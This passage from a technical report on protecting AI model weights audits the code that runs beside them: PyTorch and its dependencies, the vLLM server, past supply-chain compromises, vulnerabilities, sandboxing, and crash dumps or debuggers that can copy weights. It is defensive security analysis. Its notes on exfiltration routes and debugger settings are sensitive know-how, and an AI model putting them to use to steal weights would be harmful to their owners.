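| Published line count | Distributed Checkpoint: no published count. Safetensors: 889 lines before the tests in the main file, with comments and blanks | No published count |
| Closed binaries | None | Tectonic and VAST: no published size |
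| Suppliers | PyTorch Foundation projects; the JSON parser's project; the cryptographic library's project, if used | Meta for Tectonic; VAST Data; the HDFS, Ceph, Lustre or DAOS project; the Linux kernel for many clients |
| Class | Direct handler | Direct handler if it receives plaintext. With client-side encryption, servers are outside the TCB for secrecy, and a client in the kernel is privileged code |
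| Presence | Distributed Checkpoint: training. Safetensors: both | Both; an inference node needs only to read |

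## PyTorch and the packages loaded with it

Model weights are usually loaded into the memory of a Python process that runs PyTorch, whatever file they come from. That process also loads other packages, from NVIDIA's math libraries to small utilities, and all of them can read the weights.

### One process, one address space

An operating system gives each process its own *address space*, the range of memory the process can use, and normally stops other processes from reading it. Packages inside one process have no such protection from each other. Names in Python are private only by convention, so any package can look up another's objects or replace its functions. A package with compiled parts can read any address in the process. Any package can also copy weights back from GPU memory, as NCCL can. Recent versions of Python can run several interpreters in one process, but the interpreters still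 share its address space.

To keep a package away from the weights, the owner has to run it in another process, preferably under another user account.

A package's code can run before the program calls any of its functions. Importing a package runs the top-level code in its files. A package that comes as source code can also run a build script during installation. The weights are usually not in memory at that point, but the script can alter other packages or copy the credentials that give access to the weights.

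Some packages run code without being imported. In November 2026 an attacker published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents. According to SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026), each release added a start-up file that ran a credential stealer whenever Python started. On a training machine with either release installed, the stealer would have run at the start of every training process.

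### The layers under one matrix multiplication

To multiply the 10,240 × 10,240 matrix from the safetensors example, about 210 MB of weights, by the numbers for one token, PyTorch does roughly the following:

1. The Python interpreter reaches the multiplication in the model's code and calls PyTorch's compiled part, which is mostly C++.
2. PyTorch's *dispatcher* checks where the numbers are stored, what type they are and whether the program will need gradients, then picks the matching code.
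3. A compiled *operator* checks that the shapes fit, reserves memory for the result and calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic.
4. cuBLAS picks a GPU program that suits the shapes and the chip, and launches it through the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver.
5. The GPU program reads all 210 MB of weights, multiplies them and writes the result to GPU memory.

Only the GPU program in step 5 reads the weights. The code in the other four steps passes the matrix's address and shape, which take at most a few hundred bytes. That code is still in the trusted computing base (TCB) because it runs in the same process.

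PyTorch can also compile a model before running it. Its compiler combines several operations into one and writes GPU programs for them in *Triton*, a Python-like language with its own compiler. For matrix multiplication, according to PyTorch, the compiler can compare Triton programs with the standard operators and with programs built with NVIDIA's CUTLASS library, and keep the fastest. Using Triton avoids cuBLAS but still requires a closed NVIDIA assembler to turn Triton's output into machine code. The compilers save finished GPU programs on disk for later runs, and an owner who relies on attestation has to protect these files separately.

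cuBLAS is one of 11 NVIDIA libraries listed for a Linux build of PyTorch in a packaging recipe on the code-hosting site Tangled. Another is cuDNN, which provides neural-network operations such as convolution and attention. The rest include libraries for random numbers, Fourier transforms and sparse matrices, as well as NCCL. A language model's forward pass needs only a few of them, mainly cuBLAS, the CUDA runtime and sometimes cuDNN.

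Apart from NCCL, most of this code is closed source. cuBLAS and cuDNN each take up hundreds of megabytes and have a part that runs on the CPU and a part that runs on the GPU. A GPU program normally can't open a network connection, so a malicious version of cuBLAS would more likely send weights out through its CPU part, which runs in the Python process and has that process's network access.

### How big PyTorch is

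The best-documented count of PyTorch's lines is in OpenNN's *Source lines of code*, which compares PyTorch with OpenNN, a competing C++ library of about 35,000 lines. OpenNN's developers had an interest in making PyTorch look large, but they name the tool (cloc), the version and the folders, so anyone can repeat the count.

| Part of PyTorch 2.12.0 | Content | Source lines |
|---|---|---|
| aten | Operators on tensors | 419,000 |
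| torch/csrc | Links to Python, gradient computation, other runtime code | 352,000 |
| c10 | Core code | 50,000 |
| caffe2 | Remains of an absorbed framework | 13,000 |
| CUDA and HIP files in these folders | Mostly GPU programs, for NVIDIA and AMD | 86,000 |
| Total | | 921,000 |

One person reading 1,000 lines a day would need about 4.2 years to read this code, which excludes tests, code from other projects and everything written in Python. Factory's machine-generated guide to the source code gives a figure of about 570,000 lines for the Python part, which would take another 2.6 years. That figure probably includes tests, so the total of about 1.5 million lines is a rough upper estimate for PyTorch's own code.

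The figures also leave out code that PyTorch generates during its build. Factory describes a tool that generates the gradient code and the Python bindings from a list of operators and a list of their derivatives. An auditor could read the tool and the lists instead of the generated code, but would then have to trust that the tool works as intended.

An audit also goes out of date quickly. PyTorch 2.15, released on 28 October 2026, contains 3,117 changes from 583 contributors since version 2.14 (PyTorch, 2026). One change made a rewritten link to NCCL the default. This code passes weights to NCCL in sharded training. The old version remains in the package as a fallback, so an auditor now has to read both. Simpson (2026) writes in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* that version 2.16 should follow before the end of the year.

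### What PyTorch brings with it

PyTorch declares few dependencies for its size. The metadata that PyTorch published for the Windows package of version 2.9.1 names seven, one of them only for newer versions of Python:

| Package | Function |
|---|---|
| filelock | Stops two programs from changing a file at once |
| typing-extensions | Adds newer type annotations to older versions of Python |
| sympy | Does algebra with symbols, which the compiler uses for tensor shapes |
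| networkx | Analyses graphs |
| jinja2 | Fills in text templates, including templates for code |
| fsspec | Opens local and remote files in the same way |
| setuptools | Builds and installs packages |

Of these packages, sympy requires only mpmath, and jinja2 requires only MarkupSafe, which brings the total to nine. None of the nine has to read model weights. The usual Linux package of PyTorch for NVIDIA GPUs also requires Triton and NVIDIA's libraries.

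The number of packages loaded with PyTorch depends on who packages it. The recipe on Tangled lists ten Python packages plus Triton. These include NumPy, a numerical library, and requests, which fetches data from the web. Neither is in the official Windows list.

The Python interpreter, PyTorch, the nine packages, Triton and NVIDIA's libraries come from at least eleven producers, counting each open-source project or company once. PyTorch also bundles code from other projects, and a real training environment adds many more packages. There seems to be no published count of the organizations or maintainers behind an entire training environment. PyTorch 2.15 had 583 contributors, but that number can't replace such a count because it covers only one project and most contributors cannot approve their own changes.

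Large training jobs often add DeepSpeed, which shards models across GPUs, or Ray, which distributes work among machines. The PyTorch Foundation hosts both, as Simpson notes, but each has its own code and maintainers.

### What training needs and a forward pass does not

Suppose a layer computes *y* = *Wx*, where *W* is its weight matrix and *x* its input. In a forward pass, this takes one multiplication. Training needs two more. If *g* is the gradient of the model's error with respect to *y*, the backward pass computes

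*W*ᵀ*g*, which it hands to the previous layer, and *gx*ᵀ, the gradient for *W*.

During training, PyTorch's *autograd* system records each operation in the forward pass. For a linear layer with weights *W*, it also keeps the input *x* in memory so that it can later compute the weight gradient *gx*ᵀ, where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The optimizer then uses *gx*ᵀ to update *W*. A training script therefore needs components, such as autograd and an optimizer, that a forward pass alone does not.

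| Component | Reads weights in normal use | Needed for a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor operators | Yes | Yes |
| Autograd | Yes | No |
| Optimizer | Yes | No |
| Data loading | No | No |
| Experiment tracking | Usually not | No |
| Python interpreter | No | Only if nobody has compiled the model in advance |

Data loading and experiment tracking add risk even though they don't touch the weights. Data-loading code parses huge numbers of files from outside, often with image or audio decoders written in C. An experiment tracker sends measurements such as the training error to a dashboard, and many owners use a dashboard run by another company. In that case, the firewall must let the training process send data out, and the process could send weights over the same connection.

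The training code is hard to remove from PyTorch because it comes in the same package as the inference code. A program can stop PyTorch from recording operations for autograd, but autograd's code stays in the library. This helps explain why Zhang and Ali-Eldin found only 5% less library code, by size, for inference than for training with the same small model.

PyTorch's AOTInductor compiles a model in advance into a library that a C++ program can run without Python, and its ExecuTorch runs models on phones and embedded devices. Most servers for large language models, including the PyTorch-based vLLM, still run a full Python environment.

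Some models also need packages of their own. Hugging Face's small vision-language model SmolVLM2 needs num2words, which turns "42" into "forty-two". Hugging Face's *SmolVLM2 2.2B Instruct* includes instructions for installing num2words alongside the company's transformers library. Anyone who follows them must also trust the maintainers of num2words with the model's weights.

### Three compromised packages

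*torchtriton, December 2022.* According to PyTorch (2022), anyone who used pip to install a PyTorch nightly build (a daily test version) on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 also received a malicious copy of torchtriton, the package that then contained the Triton compiler. PyTorch kept the real package in its own index, but an attacker had uploaded another with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and pip installed that one instead.

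SecurityWeek reported that the malicious program ran only if something imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. It uploaded up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory and the contents of the folder that holds SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. It skipped files of 100,000 bytes or more, so it could not have taken a large model's weights directly, but a stolen key might have given the attacker access to a machine that held them. Stable releases of PyTorch were unaffected. PyTorch told users of the nightly builds to remove the package, clear pip's cache and install a newer build.

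In July 2025, attackers emailed PyPI users links to a copy of the site at pypj.org, one letter away from the real address. The copy relayed everything users typed to the real site, so it could capture one-time login codes as well as passwords. The scheme deceived four users. On 28 July, the attackers used one of those users' accounts to publish two malicious versions of num2words, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2025).

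The owner of num2words removed both within hours. A researcher publicly reported the first at 15:59 UTC, and the owner confirmed its removal 39 minutes later. A user warned PyPI about the phishing site on a Saturday, and the domain registrar suspended it about 47 hours later. In between, the network company Cloudflare rejected a complaint about the site as invalid. PyPI, which relies partly on volunteers, now warns users about such domains and recommends hardware security keys, which would not have worked on the false site.

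*PyTorch Lightning, April 2026.* PyTorch Lightning organizes the training loop, so it is common in training but unnecessary for a forward pass. On 30 April 2026 an attacker published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 with code that stole credentials as soon as a program imported the package. PyPI quarantined both within hours. According to Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, GitHub, where the project develops its code, had no matching release, and the attacker had built the package on a different machine from the usual one.

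The developers told users to go back to version 2.6.1, replace every credential the machine could have exposed and rebuild the machine from a clean state. They also replaced their own release credentials. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces their advisory with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. As of 12 May, the advisory still gave no cause.

None of these accounts mentions stolen weights. Credentials are small and easy to send out unnoticed, while 200 GB of weights would take about 27 minutes to send over a 1-gigabit connection. But malicious code that reached a training process through Lightning would also have had access to the weights.

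### Controlling which code runs

The usual defences make sure that a machine runs only the code its owner chose.

*Pinning* fixes the exact version of every package, and pip can also check each file against a stored hash. Pinning would have helped against the compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs call many companies' models. Users install LiteLLM from PyPI in the same way, though it is not part of PyTorch and doesn't need to run beside weights. Version 1.107.0 was malicious, and anyone who installed LiteLLM from PyPI between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC on 21 October 2026 without pinning the version was exposed, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026).

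An *internal mirror* is the owner's collection of approved packages. Machines install only from it, so a stranger's package with a familiar name never reaches them. The mirror can also delay new releases. A one-week delay would probably have kept out the malicious versions of num2words, PyTorch Lightning and LiteLLM, because their projects or PyPI removed them within hours. The owner would need to make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

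With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets an identical file. Independent builders can then check that a published package matches its source. This check could have exposed PyTorch Lightning's malicious releases, which had no matching release on GitHub. It would also have helped in December 2024, when attackers tampered with the build of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package that uses PyTorch. According to PyPI (2024), they got in through a cache the build used. Nobody outside NVIDIA can check cuBLAS or cuDNN this way without the source.

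*Signed code* shows who released a package, and provenance records show which build system produced it. PyPI's investigators used such records to trace the first malicious Ultralytics releases to the project's normal build process, but the records did not stop the releases because they came from the project's own system. LiteLLM announced a new release process after a compromise in March 2026, but later had the same problem. Attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to submit and approve malicious packages, and the project's real pipeline then signed them (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). As in the agent-framework case, the malicious code ran whenever Python started (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*).

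These measures are worth having, and attestation depends on them, but they don't reduce how much code runs. A machine with a pinned, mirrored and signed copy of PyTorch still runs about 921,000 lines of compiled-language code and a large amount of Python alongside the weights, including any flaws present when the owner approved it. Pinning can also keep a known flaw in place. An owner who stayed on PyTorch 2.9, for example, would have missed the January 2026 fix for malicious checkpoint files.

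| Field | PyTorch and its Python packages | Triton and NVIDIA's mathematical libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | PyTorch 2.12.0 for the main line count; 2.9.1 for dependencies; 2.15 current in December 2026 | CUDA 13.2, the default for PyTorch 2.15 |
| Published line count | 921,000 lines of C, C++, CUDA and HIP (OpenNN); about 570,000 of Python (Factory) | No published count |
| Closed binaries | None in PyTorch's own code; some builds include Intel's MKL library | cuBLAS and cuDNN: hundreds of megabytes each; several smaller libraries and the assembler |
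| Suppliers | The PyTorch project, the Python project and at least seven others | The Triton project; NVIDIA |
| Class | PyTorch: direct handler. Other packages in the process: privileged code, unless they process weights | cuBLAS, cuDNN and the GPU programs that Triton generates: direct handlers. The Triton compiler: privileged code |
| Presence | Both; autograd, optimizer, data loading and experiment tracking: training | Both; a model compiled in advance does not need the Triton compiler on the inference node |

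## The vLLM inference server

On an inference node, PyTorch usually runs inside an inference server, a program that takes users' requests, groups them into batches and runs the model on them. vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, is the most widely used open-source server for language models, according to *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026). A new version comes out about every two weeks. Version 0.33.0 was available by 9 November 2026, when *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data* (Chaudary, 2026) tested its access controls.

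### The path of one request

Suppose vLLM serves the 200 GB example model on a node with eight H100s, using tensor parallelism. By the formula in vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, it runs ten processes: one API server, one engine core and eight GPU workers. A text prompt passes through them roughly as *Life of a Request in vLLM V1* traces it:

1. The client sends the prompt over HTTP to the API server, which checks the request's format.
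2. The tokenizer, in the same process, converts the text into token numbers. If the request includes images or audio, the API server decodes them too.
3. The API server packs the numbers in a plain data format, msgpack, and sends them to the engine core through ZeroMQ, a messaging library.
4. The engine core's scheduler decides which requests go into the next batch and reserves space for their KV cache.
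5. The engine core tells the workers to run the batch. Each worker launches GPU programs that read its share of the weights, and the GPUs exchange activations.
6. The workers return the next token of each request. Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the answer is complete.
7. The API server converts the tokens back into text and streams it to the client.

Only the workers load the weights. vLLM splits the matrices during loading, so each worker keeps just its 25 GB. It also quantizes the weights then (stores each one with fewer bits), so the quantization code handles them directly.

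| Process | Number | Holds plaintext weights | Link to the processes that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| API server | 1 | No | Same machine; messages to the engine core |
| Engine core | 1 | No, if the workers are separate | Same machine; commands to the workers |
| GPU worker | 8 | Yes, 25 GB each | |

On a node with one GPU, the engine core apparently runs the model itself. *Life of a Request in vLLM V1* shows only two processes, and a walk-through by vLLM's developers describes a separate, simpler executor for this case. A single-GPU node doesn't need NCCL, but its scheduler shares an address space with the weights.

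The boundary between processes is useful because the API server does the riskiest work, parsing data from untrusted users, and doesn't need the weights. But all ten processes normally run under one user account in one container, so an intruder in the API server may be able to open the weight files on disk or, depending on Linux's settings, read a worker's memory. An owner could strengthen the boundary by running the API server in its own container, with no access to the weight files or GPUs.

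### Why the server is so large

vLLM's developers try to support nearly every open model on nearly every accelerator. The owner of one text model needs very little of this. The middle column below draws mainly on Factory's *vLLM*, a machine-generated guide to the code.

| Reason for the code | What vLLM supports | What one text model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model architectures | About 290 implementations | One |
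| Quantization | At least 11 formats and toolkits | One, or none |
| Hardware | NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs, Google's TPUs, several kinds of CPU | One |
| Inputs | Text, images, audio, video | Text |
| Adapters | Many sets of small added weights at once | None, unless the owner serves fine-tuned variants |
| Cache transfer between machines | Several back ends, including Mooncake, LMCache and NIXL | None, if each machine works alone |
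| Request formats | OpenAI's, Anthropic's and two others | One |

Luu's numbers are much higher, at more than 1,000 architectures and 600 types of accelerator. One implementation can serve several related architectures, which may explain the difference.

vLLM has several alternative implementations of attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Many of them depend on external libraries, according to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025).

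Removing the unused parts is harder than the table suggests. vLLM passes one object containing every setting to all of its main classes. This makes features easy to add, but the developers acknowledge that it also makes components hard to test separately. It probably makes them hard to remove as well.

### Lines, dependencies and growth

The only published line count that names a date seems to be in Codeego's *Economical and Technical Assessment* (2026), an AI-assisted report for investors. It gives 982,271 lines on 30 April 2026, without blanks and comments. That total includes about 155,000 lines of settings, documentation and web pages, and the report puts the tests at 256,108 lines. If the tests are all in Python, the rest comes to

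785,645 − 256,108 ≈ 530,000 lines of Python,

plus about 32,000 lines of C++ and its headers.

The count has no entry for CUDA files, which contain many of vLLM's GPU programs. In a copy of vLLM's code on GitHub, CUDA makes up 6.4% of the code by size and Python makes up 88.0%. Applying that ratio to the Python lines gives about 57,000 lines of CUDA, which brings the total to roughly 620,000. One person reading 1,000 lines a day would need about 2.8 years to read it all, in addition to the 4.2 years for PyTorch's compiled-language code.

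Codeego's figure of nine direct dependencies is hard to believe. Descriptions of vLLM and its flaws name at least 13 outside libraries, some of them optional: PyTorch, Transformers, FastAPI, Prometheus, ZeroMQ, msgpack, OpenCV, FlashInfer, NIXL and four that force a model's output into a given format. Nobody seems to have published a count of the full dependency tree.

These libraries can change without warning. Luu describes how vLLM's tests began to fail because the build had automatically picked up a new release of FlashInfer, a library of GPU programs. The developers now pin every package in their test system, including indirect dependencies. They also allow only the machines that build the main version to write to the shared cache of compiled code, which is a sensible precaution after the Ultralytics attack.

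Every available measure of vLLM's growth since the project started in February 2023 is steep.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 190 at the start of 2024, 740 at the end (vLLM) | 3,525 in October 2026 (Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*) |
| Changes to the code | 5,755 by April 2025 (RepositoryStats' *vllm-project / vllm*) | 23,761 by October 2026 (Ecosyste.ms) |
| Compressed source code | 8.9 MB in July 2025 (SourceForge (2025)) | 36.1 MB in May 2026 (SourceForge (2026)) |

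The source archive may also contain images and test data, so its fourfold growth doesn't necessarily mean four times as many lines of code. The rate of change is better evidence of the burden on an auditor. In June 2026 the project accepted 1,918 changes, or about 64 a day. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would have needed almost 11 hours every day.

### SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Triton

SGLang, vLLM's closest open-source rival, had nearly 300,000 lines of Python in December 2025, according to LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025). LMSYS, the non-profit that hosts SGLang, wrote a miniature version because it considered the full codebase too large for newcomers to learn from. The SGLang project says the full server runs on more than 400,000 GPUs.

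TensorRT-LLM is NVIDIA's engine for its own GPUs, so it needs no code for other makers' chips. It can use TensorRT, a closed-source NVIDIA library. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which is unrelated to the Triton language, is a general front end that passes requests to an engine such as TensorRT-LLM or vLLM, so using it usually adds code to the node instead of replacing any.

Services that span many machines may add another layer of software, such as NVIDIA's Dynamo. *Dynamo v1.3.0* (2026) lists 930 merged changes and includes a service for managing GPU memory. If that service holds weights, it is another program that handles them directly.

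### Vulnerabilities in 2025 and 2026

Ecosyste.ms listed 84 security advisories for vLLM in October 2026, most of them from the previous two years. Five are marked as duplicates. The table shows the other 79, grouped by hand based on their titles.

| Class of flaw | Number | Parts most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and exhausted memory or processors | 37 | Image, audio and video input; rules for output formats |
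| Running an attacker's code | 18 | Messaging, model loading, request handling |
| Leaking or mixing up data | 9 | Caches shared between users |
| Fetching addresses an attacker chose | 5 | Image and audio loading |
| Faulty authentication | 2 | API server |
| Other | 8 | Various |

Nearly half of the flaws therefore threaten the service rather than the secrecy of the weights. Many depend on a single optional feature. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, describes a flaw that let outsiders exhaust the server's memory through its support for Nemotron-VL, a family of vision models.

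The 18 code-execution flaws are the most dangerous for weights, and how dangerous each one is depends partly on which process it affects. Six involve messages between processes or machines and could let an attacker run code in the engine core or a worker. Six involve model files and their settings, and these matter less to a company that loads only its own models. Five involve users' requests and would probably let an attacker run code in the API server. The title of the last flaw is too vague to show which group it belongs to.

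Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* describes a request-handling flaw in vLLM versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The flaw combined a leak of memory addresses in vLLM with an error in an image decoder that vLLM gets from OpenCV and FFmpeg. A node that serves a text model doesn't need that decoder. According to the title of a later advisory, the fix was incomplete, and the leak remained in the part of the server that handles requests in Anthropic's format.

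Some of the other classes also matter for weights. One of the five address-fetching flaws let an attacker read local files, which might include keys. A flaw in the code for the GGUF quantization format exposed leftover contents of GPU memory. Chaudary found that version 0.33.0 still answered some requests that carried no key even when an API key was set, and recommends a separate gateway that lets through only approved addresses.

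Many of these errors appear only when several requests overlap, so ordinary tests miss them. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a tool that sends overlapping requests to a server, varies their timing, and repeats any run that looks suspicious. They tested vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each with a small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the developers confirmed 10, although their table lists only 13. Seven involved corrupted or poorly isolated state. In one example, a user's answer contained a value from another user's request. None of the examples exposed weights, but valid requests triggered them, often without an error message.

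Many kinds of bugs are common in LLM inference engines. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced 929 bugs from five engines to 28 types of cause.

### The same flaw in several engines

In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickle data over ZeroMQ connections without checking who had sent it. As with pickle checkpoints, whoever sent the data could run code in the receiving program. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The developers had copied it from one another, and the affected file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

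| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Switched to a new engine without the flaw |
| TensorRT-LLM | Added a check of each message's authenticity, May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes, according to Oligo |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | None, according to Oligo |

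The project's advisory, in OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, states that vLLM's developers chose not to repair the flaw in the old engine, because that engine was already off by default and the repair would have been invasive. Oligo nevertheless counts the flaw as fixed. The developers told anyone still using the old engine across several machines to keep it on a secure network, and they have since removed the engine.

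Similar flaws kept turning up in optional features that send data between machines:

- vLLM's link to the Mooncake cache-transfer system had one until version 0.8.5, according to AVID.
- In 2026 Orca Security found three unsafe uses of serialized data in SGLang. Two were in its image-generation and multi-machine features, and one was in a crash-dump tool.
- In July 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) described another in SGLang's backup system for mixture-of-experts models.
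- LMDeploy, another engine, had one in its multi-machine mode until version 0.16.0, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-76850*.

An owner who replaces vLLM with another inference server may keep some of its flaws. Searching a software bill of materials for "vLLM" would probably not have identified SGLang as affected. If a node serves its model alone, the owner can avoid most of these flaws by leaving the multi-machine features off and blocking their network ports.

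### Review the code or sandbox it

At SL4, RAND's approach to large programs that run beside the weights is to specify, audit and sign the code in advance. For vLLM, ten people each reading 1,000 lines a day would need about three months to read the estimated 620,000 lines, and six or seven new versions would come out in that time. After that, they could read only the changes, but *v0.29.0*, released in September 2026, contained 594 of them. AI tools may shorten the work. An owner could also stay on one version for longer, but would then have to miss security fixes or adapt them to that version.

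Some owners leave part of this work to a supplier. Red Hat's *Release notes* cover its AI Inference Server, a maintained product based on vLLM that has its own security advisories. The supplier can test and repair a version for many customers at once, but the owner has to trust the supplier's judgement and build system.

Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, runs the inference server in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The sandbox, gVisor, runs inside a TEE and itself handles most of the requests the server makes to the operating system. The server can communicate only with the GPU and with a proxy that encrypts its traffic. Edgeless uses the sandbox instead of regularly reviewing the inference code, which it considers impractical because outsiders write the code and update it often. It also leaves this code out of attestation.

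Edgeless designed this to protect users' data, but it would also help protect weights. Malicious code in a worker could not write the weights to an unprotected disk or open a connection to an attacker's machine. Over a fast network, such a connection might otherwise allow the theft of 200 GB in minutes.

The sandbox cannot stop the server from reading the weights, because the server has to multiply with them. Malicious code could still hide them in its answers. Suppose the node produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes of text each:

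200 GB ÷ 40 KB per second = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

That would take up the node's entire output, and users would notice. If the code used 1% of the output, the theft would take about 16 years. A limit on how much text each customer can receive would slow it further. Smaller secrets, such as a decryption key, would fit in a single answer, so the key should stay outside the sandbox.

The server also needs to send commands through the sandbox to the kernel-mode GPU driver, so a flaw in the driver could allow an escape from the sandbox. A model that spans several machines needs a network connection between them, which adds another possible escape route. The sandbox also doesn't protect against errors inside the server. For example, the cache error that Zhao and colleagues found would send one user's data to another through the encryption proxy, which is an approved route.

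Edgeless argues more convincingly against reviewing the server than against attesting it. Recording a fingerprint of each new version takes little work, even if nobody has read the code, and it shows the owner exactly which program received the weights. An owner can run a pinned, attested version in a sandbox and spend the available review time on the sandbox, the proxy and the code that handles keys.

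| Field | vLLM | SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Triton Inference Server |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 0.33.0, available by November 2026; line count from April 2026 | SGLang: line count from December 2025 |
| Published line count | 982,271, including tests, settings and documentation but apparently not CUDA (Codeego) | SGLang: nearly 300,000 of Python (LMSYS). Others: no published count |
| Closed binaries | None in its own code; it uses NVIDIA's closed libraries through PyTorch | TensorRT, if used: no published size |
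| Suppliers | The vLLM project and those of at least 13 outside libraries, some optional | LMSYS for SGLang; NVIDIA for the other two; the projects behind their libraries |
| Class | GPU workers: direct handlers. API server and engine core: privileged code if they can reach the weight files or the workers' memory. On one GPU, the engine core's process holds the weights | SGLang and TensorRT-LLM: direct handlers. Triton: depends on whether the engine runs in its process |
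| Presence | Inference, including text generation during reinforcement learning | Inference |

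## Debuggers, profilers and crash dumps

Several diagnostic tools copy memory in bulk, even though they don't need the weights it contains. An engineer investigating a GPU worker crash may need to see what was in the worker's memory, which is mostly weights and KV cache. If a tool saves that memory to a file, the file includes the weights and is often stored somewhere that nobody set up to protect them.

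### Core dumps and kernel crash dumps

A *core dump* is a copy of a process's memory that the Linux kernel can save when the process crashes. The user running the process, or an administrator, can also trigger one by sending the process a signal. The kernel traditionally writes the file to the process's current directory, but many distributions pass it to a service that stores it elsewhere.

According to Debian's manual page, the dump by default includes ordinary working memory but omits pages mapped from files. It never includes device memory mapped into the process, so it leaves out weights on the GPU, but it may include copies in host memory. If a loader maps an unencrypted weight file into memory, the dump doesn't include those pages, but if the loader has to decrypt the file, the plaintext is in ordinary working memory and goes into the dump. Encrypting the weight files protects the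 weights on disk but makes a crash during loading more likely to expose them. Even a dump without weights may contain the decryption key, which is typically only 32 bytes long, so the loader should erase the key as soon as it has finished using it.

An owner can switch off core dumps by setting their maximum size to zero. The kernel doesn't enforce this limit when it passes the dump to another program, so the receiving program needs the same setting. A loader can also mark the memory that holds weights so that the kernel leaves it out of the dump.

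If the Linux kernel crashes, *kdump* can start a small reserve kernel that saves the machine's memory, usually to /var/crash. An administrator can also trigger a dump deliberately or disable kdump. The usual filter excludes the page cache and ordinary processes' memory, and with them most weights, though the GPU driver's staging buffers may remain. Without the filter, the dump contains everything in host memory.

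### GPU core dumps

NVIDIA's driver can make a similar file for GPU memory. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* describes the defaults. The feature is off unless an environment variable or the program's own code enables it. Once enabled, the driver saves all the GPU memory it can reach when an error occurs, such as an access to an invalid address. It writes a separate file for each process in that process's current directory, named core.cuda followed by the machine's name and the process number. The driver also triggers a host core dump unless that setting is turned off.

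A program that hangs produces no error, so engineers can also request a dump. A second setting makes the driver watch a named pipe (a file through which processes exchange data), and anyone who can write to the pipe can trigger a dump. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* demonstrates this on a GPU program that loops forever.

An inference server cannot reliably prevent these dumps, because environment variables set before CUDA starts permanently override the program's own settings. Whoever controls how the server starts therefore decides whether dumps are allowed.

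vLLM developer Kaichao You (2025), in *CUDA Core Dump*, advises engineers to leave GPU memory out, because a full dump of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Kaichao You also suggests saving the file in permanent storage, since a container may disappear after a crash. That is sensible for a small dump, but a full one would outlast the container and any access controls that came with it.

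In the example with eight H100s, each worker's GPU holds 25 GB of the model's 200 GB of weights. The table gives estimates of how much of the 200 GB could end up in dump files.

| Event on the inference node | Weights in the files |
|---|---|
| Host core dump of one worker during loading | Up to 25 GB, or more if it decrypts whole files before splitting them |
| Kernel crash dump with the usual filter | Probably only what remains in staging buffers |
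| Kernel crash dump without a filter | Up to 200 GB, if host memory still holds the model |
| GPU core dump from one worker | 25 GB |
| GPU core dumps from all eight workers | 200 GB |
| The same eight dumps with GPU memory left out | Fragments in the chips' registers, under 0.3 GB |

Together, the eight GPU dumps could total up to 640 GB, because the server fills most of the remaining memory with KV cache. In the 64-GPU training cluster described earlier, one machine's dumps would hold about an eighth of the model, plus any layers that machine had gathered at the time.

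NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about the flag that leaves global memory, where the weights are, out of a crash dump. According to the programming reference, the flag omits only global data that belongs to no context (a program's session on the GPU), but according to the debugger guide, it omits all global memory. An owner can test the flag by filling a model with a recognizable pattern, forcing a dump and searching the file for that pattern. Another flag is safer because it logs the error without writing a dump.

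### Debuggers attached to a running program

NVIDIA's debugger, cuda-gdb, can attach to a running program, pause its GPUs and read their memory. It normally stores only temporary files, in /tmp, but its user can save memory to a file. One setting makes a program wait after a GPU error, with its memory intact, until a debugger attaches. A companion program, cuda-gdbserver, accepts commands over a network port, which owners should keep closed on machines that hold weights.

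Some Linux distributions stop a debugger from attaching to a running process. According to NVIDIA's guide, users can get around this by running the debugger as an administrator or by setting the kernel option ptrace_scope to zero. The guide also explains how to make that setting permanent.

When Linux's `ptrace_scope` setting is 0, a process can generally read the memory of any other process under the same user account. The setting therefore determines whether an intruder in vLLM's API server can read the workers' host memory. An engineer who lowers it to 0 for debugging and forgets to change it back removes a useful barrier. At the strictest value, 3, nobody can attach to any process until the machine restarts.

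### Profilers and memory snapshots

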